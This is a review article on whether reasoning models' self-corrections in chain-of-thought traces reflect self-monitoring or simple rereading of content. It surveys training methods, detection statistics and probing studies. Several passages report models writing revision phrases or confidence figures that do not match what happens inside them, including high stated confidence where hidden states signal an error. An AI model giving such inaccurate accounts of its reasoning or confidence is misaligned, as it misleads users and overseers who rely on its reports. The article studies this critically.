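# Error detection and backtracking in reasoning models: self-monitoring or re-evaluation of content?

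## What do reasoning models do when they go back over their work?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Partway through a trace, the model will often write something like "wait, that's wrong", return to an earlier step and try again. Students working on paper do much the same, and psychologists credit them with metacognition, the capacity to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. Researchers disagree about how far that term applies to reasoning models. The model may be keeping track of how its reasoning is going, or it may only be rereading the text and finding an error, as it could in anyone's work.

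### How a language model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its basic training consists of predicting the next word of existing text (Understanding AI, *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*). Given any text, the trained model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program samples one token, meaning it picks one at random according to those probabilities, then adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The model's input therefore includes the user's question and everything the model has written so far.

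Because each token is drawn at random, a model can write one to which it gave a low probability. Suppose it gives "7" a probability of 95 per cent and "6" a probability of 1 per cent. The program will pick the 6 about once in a hundred draws. The 6 then stays in the input for every later token, so the model can correct it only by writing more text.

A model computes the probabilities for the next token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers for each token position, called a hidden state, and the last layer's hidden state at the newest position yields the probabilities. In the usual design, a hidden state depends only on the model's fixed weights and the tokens up to that position, so it would be the same, apart from rounding, if a stranger had written those tokens. This doesn't quite rule out self-monitoring, because the hidden state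 just before the 6 carries the model's strong leaning towards 7, and the computations for later tokens have access to it. A model can therefore in principle use a record of what it was about to write, as well as the text itself. However, the same leaning would be there if the stranger had written the 6.

### How a language model becomes a reasoning model

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, brought reasoning models to wide notice. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved on average 12 per cent of the problems on that year's AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, while o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each. OpenAI attributed the gain to reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program makes attempts, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat what scored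 well. It described the outcome in psychological terms, saying that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes". Users could not check this because OpenAI hid the raw traces and showed a model-written summary instead.

A fuller account of the training came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers started from a model with only its basic training and produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. On a mathematics problem an attempt earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not, with a separate reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The method then scored each attempt against the others in its group:

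A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of the 16 attempts at a question succeed, then, ignoring the format reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful attempt scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts and lowers it for those in failed ones, within limits on how far one update may shift the model. Every token in an attempt shares that attempt's score. A "wait" in a successful attempt is therefore reinforced equally whether it led the model to catch a mistake or interrupted correct reasoning, and any mistakes in that attempt are reinforced just as much.

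DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over the training run, and its answers grew much longer. DeepSeek also counted ten words that three people had picked as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The company called this an "aha moment" and published an example from an intermediate version of the model. Working on an equation with nested square roots, the model squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and starts again from the beginning.

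That example became the best-known case of a model catching its own mistake, but the text DeepSeek printed shows no mistake. The algebra before the exclamation is correct, and the lines after it repeat the same squaring. There may have been an error in the part DeepSeek cut. The timing of the spike may also be explained by a change in training. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and it reports that length and performance both jumped as a result.

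*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined where the word "wait" comes from, using 18 runs of reinforcement learning on base models that hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. "Hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace it. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released every stage of its training, the rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand during a middle stage, when the training data began to include reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning applied directly to that model then raised the rate from about 4.9 to 12.4.

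This is some evidence against the claim that DeepSeek-R1-Zero discovered reflection unaided, but does not refute it. The runs covered models of up to 32 billion parameters, all on English mathematics, while DeepSeek's has 671 billion. However, DeepSeek says that its base model had already been trained on a good deal of reasoning-trace text, and that some of the web pages in its data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Models also evidently gain some capacity to reconsider before reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models faulty reasoning followed by the word "Wait," and found that they openly reflected on it more often as pre-training went on. Most likely, reinforcement learning often amplifies a habit that models learned from their training data.

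By late 2026 the strongest models all reason this way routinely. Anthropic describes the thinking in Claude Fable 5.2 as always on, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists levels of reasoning effort from low to max, with no "none" setting. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not release their models' raw reasoning traces. Outsiders who study revision therefore work largely with open models such as DeepSeek-R1, and researchers on both sides of the argument told the magazine that findings from smaller open models may not carry over to the newest products.

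### One trace, two readings

Here is an invented problem. One shelf holds 3 boxes and another holds 4; each box contains 12 pencils; how many pencils are there? And here is an invented trace:

> I could work out how many pencils one shelf holds and double it. But the shelves don't hold the same number of boxes, so doubling won't work. I'll count the boxes first. 3 + 4 = 6, so there are 6 boxes. 6 × 12 = 72. Wait, that's wrong. 3 + 4 is 7, not 6. So 7 × 12 = 84. Let me double-check. 3 × 12 = 36, 4 × 12 = 48, and 36 + 48 = 84. The answer is 84.

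The model leaves a dead end when it gives up on doubling. It had written nothing false by then, but the plan would not have led to the answer. It corrects a mistake when it replaces 6 with 7, and then has to redo the multiplication that depended on the 6. Both are cases of backtracking, which means abandoning an earlier step or approach and taking another. The passage that begins "Let me double-check" is a case of re-checking, which means going over a step or an answer again, and here it changes nothing. The correction presumably involved some re-checking too, since the model had to come back to "3 + 4 = 6" to find the mistake.

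Researchers who count revisions often don't separate these, because counting words is easy. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) used a list of 17 keywords to identify self-reflection, and "wait" alone made up about 97 per cent of the instances the list caught in DeepSeek-R1's output. But the word has more than one use. *Oops, Wait* (2026) divides its uses by whether they come before or after the point in a trace where the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, "wait" tends to reopen or extend the reasoning. After it, the model has usually reached its solution, and the word introduces a double-check or a restatement. The "wait" in the pencil trace is of the first kind. If the model had written "Wait, let me double-check" after reaching 84, a word count would have scored the two the same, although only one of them repaired anything. It takes experiments to measure how often real revisions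 repair something, because a single trace can't show this.

On the content reading, a model that corrects "3 + 4 = 6" in its own trace uses its knowledge of arithmetic to judge that the sum is false, just as it would in a pupil's homework. It then writes the kind of thing that follows a spotted error in its training text, such as "That's wrong." This remark is about the sum, and nothing in the process has to represent the fact that the model wrote the sum itself.

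On the self-monitoring reading, some process in the model tracks how its reasoning is going, and the model revises its work because that process detects an error. The process might, for instance, respond to the gap between the 7 that the model favoured and the 6 that sampling produced. "That's wrong" is then a remark about the model's own performance, even if the words that follow are about a sum.

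The self-monitoring and re-evaluation readings predict the same text. They differ over what the model's judgement is about and what triggered the revision, and the text doesn't show either. A model could also work one way on easy arithmetic and the other way on a long proof, so the explanation of the pencil trace need not apply every time a model writes "wait".

### Monitoring, control and the first person

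Psychologists divide metacognition into monitoring and control. Monitoring means estimating how one's own thinking is going, such as whether one knows a name that won't come to mind, can solve a problem, or has just given an answer that is likely to be right. Control means acting on that estimate by spending longer, changing strategy or giving up. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the experimental study of monitoring to Josef Hart, who showed in 1965 that people's feeling of knowing something they can't currently recall is a reliable guide to whether they can remember it. Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens later described monitoring and control as information passing between two levels, one that does the thinking and one that keeps a model of it.

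Some of these estimates rest on beliefs about oneself ("I'm bad at geometry"). Others rest on feelings that arise during the work, such as a sense of ease. According to the encyclopedia, these feelings depend more on how the processing runs than on its content. They can mislead, as when people reasoning in a hurry take the ease with which an answer came as a sign that it is correct. Self-monitoring can therefore be inaccurate, and a system that only re-reads its work may catch nearly every error, so good correction is not in itself evidence of monitoring.

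The pencil trace shows control, at least in a loose sense, because the model drops 72 and computes 84. Whether it also shows monitoring is disputed. Much writing about language models ignores the difference between control and monitoring. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers often use "metacognition" for plain reflection on and revision of a model's output, which matches the psychological usage only loosely. The psychological usage has no single definition either, because psychologists disagree about whether monitoring requires beliefs about one's own mind.

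A trace in which the model seems to say it has caught a mistake doesn't settle whether it is monitoring itself, because the wording may come from how the developer trained it to write. DeepSeek's paper gives an example. DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for the public, the company had annotators rewrite traces in a natural, conversational style, used these as examples for a language model to rewrite more, and had people check the output. DeepSeek-R1 writes "I" far more often, and the paper says its vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". DeepSeek said it chose this style because users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging, but warned that it may lead them to trust the model more than they should.

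A model can also become more accurate while using fewer words such as "Wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 512 correct traces in which sentences opened with "Wait", after which it wrote the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear once in three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41 to 78 per cent. In a 2024 experiment described in Quanta Magazine, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. If a model can use dots to carry out a computation, a trace can also contain a sentence such as "I made a mistake" that does not describe anything that happened in the model.

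None of this is evidence for the content reading. Kou and colleagues point out that a model can reflect without ever writing "wait", and the same is true of monitoring. A phrase the model learned from people's writing can also still mean something, just as children learn to say "I was wrong" from adults and sometimes mean it.

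## Do the revisions follow the model's actual mistakes?

A model that revised its work at random would sometimes repair a mistake, so a few striking repairs prove little. Revisions track mistakes only if the model revises wrong steps more often than right ones, and if its revisions change wrong answers more often than right answers. Researchers who study detection, whether of faint sounds or of tumours on a scan, sort the outcomes into four kinds, and the same scheme fits revision:

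| | The model revises the step | The model leaves the step alone |
|---|---|---|
| The step is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| The step is right | False alarm | Correct rejection |

In the pencil trace, changing 6 to 7 is a hit. The double-check of 84 is a correct rejection, because the model rechecked a right answer and kept it. Going back to 72 would then have been a false alarm.

The hit rate is the share of wrong steps that the model revises, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right steps that it revises. Neither means much alone. A model that rewrote every line would score 100 per cent on both, and would separate right from wrong no better than a model that never revised anything. A standard measure called d′ (d-prime) combines the two:

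d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the model revises right and wrong steps at the same rate. Revising 64 per cent of wrong steps and 36 per cent of right ones gives a d′ of about 0.7.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that a model was weak at telling its right answers from its wrong ones (d′ = 0.70) when the task was to judge how one sentence bears on another. On the 3,395 items where the model corrected itself often enough to study, it changed 73 per cent of the wrong answers it had rejected and 40 per cent of the right answers it had rejected. It almost never changed an answer it had endorsed. Accuracy rose from 59.4 to 66.1 per cent, so even a poor detector can help if the model acts less readily on false alarms than on real errors.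 Detecting an error is also easier than repairing it. When the model replaced a wrong answer it had rejected, the new answer was right about 90 per cent of the time on these items, but on trivia questions only about a third of its changes led to a right answer.

In that experiment the model had to check every answer. Spontaneous revision is harder to score, because someone has to mark each step of traces that can run to thousands of words. Most researchers use an easier method and compare the final answers of traces with and without a revision, which can be very misleading.

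### A million traces

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, collected over a million traces from three small models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, that they had trained with DeepSeek's group-scoring method. The smallest model worked on mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides blocks around a crowded grid to free one car. The researchers saved 20 versions of it over the course of training and had each version attempt every problem eight times at each of four randomness settings.

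They counted a "shift" only where the trace contained a phrase such as "wait" or "scratch that" and the model materially changed its plan at that point, for instance by rejecting an earlier idea or switching method. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the plan had changed, and any doubtful case counted as no shift. On a sample of 20 traces, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators 90 per cent of the time, although the annotators agreed with one another only 70 per cent of the time.

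About 6.3 per cent of all traces contained a shift. For the smallest model, 2.57 per cent of the traces with a shift ended in a correct answer, against 16.44 per cent of the rest. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro concluded that shifts are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior" and not a mechanism of self-correction. The two percentages are the study's most quotable result, but they say very little about shifts, as the breakdown by task makes clear:

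| Task | Traces | Share with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Difference on the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% | −8.3 points |
| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% | +3.3 points (could be chance) |

The model solved fewer than one in 4,000 Rush Hour puzzles, and it shifted on them far more often than on any other task. The table implies that Rush Hour supplies about 46,000 of the 55,000 traces with a shift (83 per cent), but only 41 per cent of the traces without one. The overall contrast therefore mostly compares a puzzle the model almost never solved with a mixture of tasks it sometimes solved. Leaving out Rush Hour raises the two figures to about 15 and 28 per cent.

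The mathematics result is more informative. Traces with a shift did worse by 18 points, but some of that gap arises because the model shifts more on problems it tends to get wrong anyway. Each of the 500 problems had 640 traces, so d'Aliberti and Ribeiro could also compare traces with and without a shift on the same problem. They estimated that traces with a shift still did worse, by 8.3 points. The estimate was nearly the same for the 7-billion-parameter model, although its raw gap was 38 points, and it was 5.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter model.

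These were weak models, and the mathematics prompt limited them to 750 tokens of output, which leaves little room to recover from a wrong start. The prompts also invited reconsideration. The crossword prompt supplied the sentence to write when a check failed ("Wait, we need to reconsider..."), so some of these shifts are not strictly spontaneous.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran two much larger models to see whether the pattern held. For one of them, DeepSeek-R1, they give two incompatible shift rates on mathematics: between 0.00 and 0.25 per cent in the main text, and about 5 per cent in their tables. The tables include counts of shifts (188 of 4,000 traces at one setting), so they are probably the more reliable. On those figures, DeepSeek-R1 solved 54 per cent of the problems without a shift and 20 per cent with one. But it should have solved nearly all of them. In the traces that Chen, Wu and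 colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, collected, DeepSeek-R1 solved 96 per cent of the problems it attempted from the same collection. The token limit may explain the difference, and a model forced to stop early is a poor guide to how its revisions normally turn out.

If an internal sense of uncertainty triggered shifts, the study should have found more of them where the model's next-token probabilities were spread over many options. It did on crosswords and Rush Hour, but on mathematics each standard deviation of extra uncertainty went with roughly 40 per cent lower odds of a shift. The test is crude because the researchers averaged uncertainty over the whole trace, and a shift might depend on a spike at one step. Still, the result does not support the idea that the small models revised their mathematics when they were least sure of it.

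### Why a good detector can look harmful

Comparing traces on the same problem removes one source of error, that hard problems cause both revision and failure. Another remains, because two attempts at one problem can differ in whether the model made a mistake, and a model that detects its mistakes will revise mostly in the attempts that contain them.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one problem and goes wrong in 40 of them. It catches 20 of those mistakes, repairs 10, and never revises an attempt that was going well, so revision raises its accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent. Yet only 10 of the 20 revised attempts end correctly (50 per cent), compared with 60 of the 80 unrevised ones (75 per cent). The revised attempts look worse by 25 points, even though every revision responded to a real mistake.

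Now suppose the problem is harder and the same model goes wrong in 80 attempts. It catches 40 mistakes and repairs 20. Half of the revised attempts still end correctly, but only 20 of the 60 unrevised ones do. Revision now looks beneficial, even though the model's ability to detect and repair mistakes hasn't changed.

An 8-point deficit on mathematics is therefore compatible both with revisions that track mistakes quite well and with random revisions that derail good attempts. Telling these apart requires knowing whether the model was heading toward a correct answer just before and just after each revision.

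### Changes of mind without words

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, came closer to a before-and-after comparison by studying Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that deliberates without writing anything. Huginn passes its hidden state through the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. Its developers varied the number of passes during training, so the hidden state after any pass can be turned directly into the answer the model would give if it stopped there.

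Cui and Ye read off these provisional answers over 30 passes on 260 four-option questions. They counted a backtrack when one option led for at least three passes in a row and another option then led for at least three and became the final answer. For example, when asked how starfish are classified, the model first leaned towards "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm". The model backtracked in 32 per cent of cases, and its accuracy in those was 34 per cent higher than in the rest. In 72 per cent of backtracks, it left the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which is usually the most tempting one.

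That looks like the reverse of what d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found, but the two results needn't conflict. If the model tends to settle first on a plausible wrong answer, it will be wrong in many of the cases where it never revises its answer, as in the harder of the two imaginary problems above.

The study also leaves the false-alarm rate unknown, so it can't show whether the model's revisions track its mistakes. Cui and Ye sort the abandoned answers into the most similar, second most similar and least similar wrong options, and these add up to 100 per cent. Either the model never left a right answer for a wrong one, which would be remarkable, or the table omits those cases. With three wrong options, the 72 per cent should also be compared with a third, not the quarter they use. Only 52 per cent of backtracks ended on the right answer. One small model and 260 questions are limited evidence,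 but the method avoids the problem of wording because it doesn't rely on counting words such as "wait".

### Early repairs and late bursts

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied when backtracks occur. They ran Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, 100 times on each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its reasoning mode switched off, then scored each line of the traces from 0 to 100 for backtracking.

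On the 2024 problems, counting lines with middling scores or higher as backtracks, 93 to 96 per cent of correct traces had at least one, as did almost every wrong trace. The few traces without one were nearly all correct, but the presence of a backtrack barely predicts a wrong answer, since about 28 per cent of traces with one were wrong, against 27 per cent of all traces. Correct and wrong traces differed far more in how many backtracks they had and where. Wrong traces had on average 4.7 clusters of backtracks close together, which the researchers call bursts, against 1.8 in correct ones. In the last twentieth of the trace, a line in a wrong trace had a 21 to 25 per cent chance of being a backtrack, compared with 4 to 5 per cent in a correct trace. Wrong traces also had more bursts with two other models, and on olympiad problems and graduate-level science questions, though the difference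 was weaker on the science questions.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi infer that early, isolated repairs are healthy and that late clusters are a sign of trouble. They point out that the first backtrack typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. But the median wrong trace was about 14,900 words long, against 5,800 for correct ones, so the first backtrack probably came earlier in wrong traces as a fraction of their length. The claim that early repair is healthy therefore depends on whether position is measured in words or as a fraction of the trace.

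Backtracking in the first few thousand words is almost useless for predicting whether an attempt will succeed, judging by the researchers' own filter. They trained a rule to predict failure from the backtracks so far and discarded the traces it flagged. Applied after 2,000 words on the 2024 problems, the rule discarded 22 per cent of the traces, and accuracy among the rest rose from 73.2 to 73.5 per cent. Applied after 5,000 words, it discarded 65 per cent, and accuracy among the rest fell to 68.2 per cent. The researchers compare the rule with discarding every trace that runs past the same length, and it easily beats that, but in these two tests it had little or no benefit over keeping every trace.

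Late bursts of backtracking are associated with failure, and there are at least two possible explanations. The model may be revising good and bad steps alike, or it may be repeatedly and correctly detecting that it has no valid solution without being able to find one. The bursts alone can't distinguish these explanations. The main figures also pool easy and hard problems, so part of the association will come from differences in difficulty.

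### Counting words and trusting judges

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they identify a revision, since "wait" has several uses (Section 1). When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro replaced their two-part test with a search for cue phrases only, they flagged four times as many mathematics traces, and the accuracy gap shrank from 14 points to 4. Most of the extra traces contained a cue phrase but no change of plan.

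Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, give an even clearer case. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions by imitating a stronger model that wrote terse traces and seldom reconsidered anything. After training, the share of its traces containing a backtracking phrase fell from 100 to 13 per cent, while its accuracy rose from 1.2 to 31 per cent. The gain came from learning chemistry, but it shows how little the phrases had helped. When they told the trained model to consider alternatives before answering, it used the phrases 2.4 times as often but was no more accurate.

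For closed models, even the word counts are based on summaries of the reasoning. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), a study of how models follow lines in images, counted signs of self-correction in Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only in the summaries that their developers provide, which can easily leave out a hesitation.

The alternative is to judge each revision separately. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) does this by sorting every backtrack into one of four grades, from invalid to perfect. This is practical in tasks where a program can check each step. In ordinary mathematics, researchers have to ask another language model, or the same one, whether a step was wrong and whether the revision fixed it. When the judge misses an error, revising that step is counted as a false alarm and leaving it alone as a correct rejection. This probably makes detection look better if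 the judge misses the same errors as the model being tested, and worse if it misses errors that the model caught.

### Checks that change nothing

Many re-checks change nothing. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, had GPT-5 label the steps in traces from four open models on four sets of competition mathematics problems. Reflective steps often made up a third or more of the trace. Their share was highest on the easiest set, where one would expect it to be lowest if reflection followed mistakes. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40 to 58 per cent of the reflective steps were re-checks of an earlier result, and 85 to 95 per cent of those re-checks confirmed it.

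Long and colleagues treat the high share of re-checks that only confirm earlier results as waste, and they are right about efficiency. By interrupting re-checks that resembled past useless ones, they cut token use by up to 20 per cent without losing accuracy. But the high share is weaker evidence that re-checks fail to track mistakes. If 95 per cent of a model's intermediate results are correct and it picks results to check at random, 95 per cent of the checks will confirm them. If the model aims its checks well, the share will be lower but may still be high. To tell these cases apart, one would need the error rate among the results that the model never checked. Re-checks that correct 10 per cent of what they examine would be well aimed if only 2 per cent of the unchecked results were wrong, but no better than random if 10 per cent were.

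Chen and colleagues examined the checks a model makes after reaching an answer, since the answers before and after these checks are easy to compare. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ, another open reasoning model, corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Its hit rate was therefore zero and its false-alarm rate was above zero, so its final checks slightly lowered its accuracy. Most of these checks repeated the original reasoning, which would tend to repeat the original mistake.

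The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of the models had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut the trace off at that answer, and prompted the model to look for the cause of the failure and change its strategy. The models corrected 43 of the answers, so they evidently could fix many of the mistakes they had missed. But all 62 answers were wrong to begin with, so the experiment can't show how many right answers the same prompt would have spoiled.

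Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, asked whether individual steps affect the answer at all. To test a step, they slightly altered the numbers in it, made the model answer at once, and measured how far its confidence in its usual final answer moved. They did this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's score is the average of the two effects, ignoring their sign:

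score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. A step that moves the model's confidence by one percentage point in one condition and not at all in the other falls exactly on this cutoff. By this test, nearly 60 per cent of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote on a standard mathematics set were decorative. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely intact, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

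Most of the decorative steps were routine calculations, but some were self-checks. A low score for a check is ambiguous when the earlier reasoning is sound, because a check that confirms a right answer should change nothing. The real test is the condition with altered earlier steps, where the earlier work is wrong and a correct check should bring the model back to the right answer. Zhao and colleagues show a case where the check reaches the right result but the model still gives the wrong answer. By adjusting the hidden states to make the model rely more on such checks, they corrected the answer in at best 51 per cent of such cases.

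This is good evidence that a model can write a sound check without using it. It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary reasoning, because the researchers forced an answer immediately after the step, and a check might not affect the answer until several lines later.

Models also leave many errors in place and still reach the right answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that contained a reasoning error but ended with the correct answer. In eight of them, the model repaired the error or abandoned the line of exploration that contained it. In the other 16, the model never dealt with the error, which in most cases was in a side remark or was too small to affect the answer.

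### Do stronger models track their mistakes better?

Evidence on the newer models is limited and mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models tend to write fewer decorative steps, but not always. About 35 per cent of steps were decorative in Kimi-K2.6, an open model with around a trillion parameters, compared with just under 30 per cent in the much smaller Nemotron3-Super-120B. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the newer MiniMax-M2 and found that its self-checks were more effective than DeepSeek-R1's.

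The late bursts also appear in a stronger model. Qwen3.5-9B got 93 per cent of its 300 attempts at the 2024 AIME problems right, and its wrong attempts still had nearly twice as many bursts as its correct ones. But that comparison depends on about 20 wrong attempts. As models improve, researchers will need far more attempts, or harder problems, to find enough mistakes to study.

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani et al., 2026) tested models as recent as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one task, the model had to name the group behind a cyberattack while the evidence arrived in batches over four to six turns, and models rarely gave up their first guess. The researchers had turned the models' own reasoning off or down to a minimum, so this shows how readily the models change an answer without deliberating at length. In other tasks, the researchers asked some models to write out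 their reasoning, and longer traces went with lower accuracy. Harder questions produce longer traces, so this result has the same weakness as the older ones.

*AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of picture puzzles, comes closer to testing whether revisions follow mistakes, because it tracks how a model forms, rejects and replaces its guesses within a single trace. None of these studies measures hit and false-alarm rates for the spontaneous revisions of the leading closed models, and outsiders can't measure them without the raw traces.

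### What would tracking say about the two readings?

Even if someone measured these rates and found that a leading model revises 80 per cent of its wrong steps and 2 per cent of its right ones, the result would favour neither explanation, because a model that only rereads its text could do as well as one that monitors itself. A bad score wouldn't settle the question either, since both processes can work poorly.

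In the findings above, DeepSeek-R1's double-checks rarely found anything of substance, and Qwen3-8B wrote backtracking phrases in every trace while getting almost every reaction wrong. So when such a model writes "wait, that's wrong", a reader can't assume that anything in the model has detected a mistake.

The circumstances of a revision are more useful evidence than its success rate. Chen and colleagues quote a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 calculates that a triangle has an area of 81, recalls that the problem gives one part of it an area of 288, concludes that it has relied on a drawing that isn't to scale, and starts again. Any competent reader could find the contradiction in the text, so re-evaluation of content fully explains this correction. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) separates corrections like this one, which follow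 a clear sign of error, from corrections where the model decides to re-examine its work without one.

Unprompted re-examinations could be evidence of self-monitoring, but only if they fall on wrong steps more often than on right ones. Otherwise, habit explains them. That study can't settle the question because it sorted only responses that ended correctly, and because the judge may have missed signs of error. Probes have found signs of error in hidden states even where the model's written confidence stays high, as in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), so a re-examination with no visible cause could still have an internal one. Even then, that cause might be an unwritten judgement about the mathematics, which the content reading allows.

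## Does a model register errors that it never mentions?

A model's hidden states may differ between sound and faulty reasoning even when the model doesn't mention an error. Researchers look for these differences with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from hidden states.

### How a probe works

The method in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* is typical. Yuan and colleagues had a model work through 100 mathematics problems and labelled each trace 1 if its final answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. They saved the hidden state h at the last token of each trace. Then they fitted a weight for each of its numbers, together written w, and a constant b, so that the formula

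p(error) = σ(w · h + b)

gave high values for wrong traces and low values for right ones. The term w · h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe leaves the model itself unchanged. Yuan and colleagues repeated this at many layers and kept the layer that worked best.

Probes are usually scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong trace a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two wrong traces score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the probe puts five of the six possible pairs in the right order, so its AUROC is 0.83.

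### What the probe finds and the text leaves out

On Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that is not a reasoning model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence was much less informative, averaging 4.55 on a five-point scale in wrong traces and 4.87 in right ones. In 65 per cent of the wrong traces, the model stated a confidence of 4 or more while the probe estimated the chance of an error at above one half.

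The signal also appeared early, with a probe on the hidden state after the first reasoning step scoring 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that saw only the words of that step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors internally while expressing confidence in them, which the researchers call hidden error awareness.

The headline score from Yuan and colleagues comes from one of their best cases. Across nine models, scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.98 in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training problems for testing. These scores are inflated because they were also used to choose the best layer. Yuan and colleagues list results on 200 fresh problems for only five models, and the smallest model's score fell from 0.92 to 0.72. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on the larger model's traces,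 scored 0.85.

The 0.59 is also a weak measure of how much information the text contains about the result, because that classifier only weighted word counts. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) gave a text classifier eleven better features, such as how often the model checked its work and how long its sentences were. On complete traces from two small reasoning models, this classifier scored 0.78 and 0.77 at predicting the final result, compared with 0.81 for a probe on hidden states. The hidden states seemed to contain some information that those features missed, but much less than a comparison with word counts suggests.

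Stated confidence seems nearly useless for detecting a mistake at the step where it occurs. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had four non-reasoning models write a confidence figure after every step, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step in each trace. At that step, the models' average confidence was between 95 and 99.9 per cent. Their figures separated correct steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of between 0.50 and 0.56. So these models did not report their errors when asked to rate each step, even if their hidden states registered them.

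### Forecasting a failure is not detecting an error

Yuan and colleagues found that, on a set of 89 traces, the probe scored 0.79 after the first step and 0.80 at the end of the trace. Many traces go wrong after the first step, so a probe that mainly detected mistakes should have scored much higher at the end. The signal therefore seems unlikely to be error detection.

Probes can even predict failure before the model has written anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) does this for mathematics, and *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does it for programming tasks, with a score of 0.84 compared with 0.66 when using prompt length alone. The model has not yet made an error to detect at that point, so its hidden states may encode only how hard the question is.

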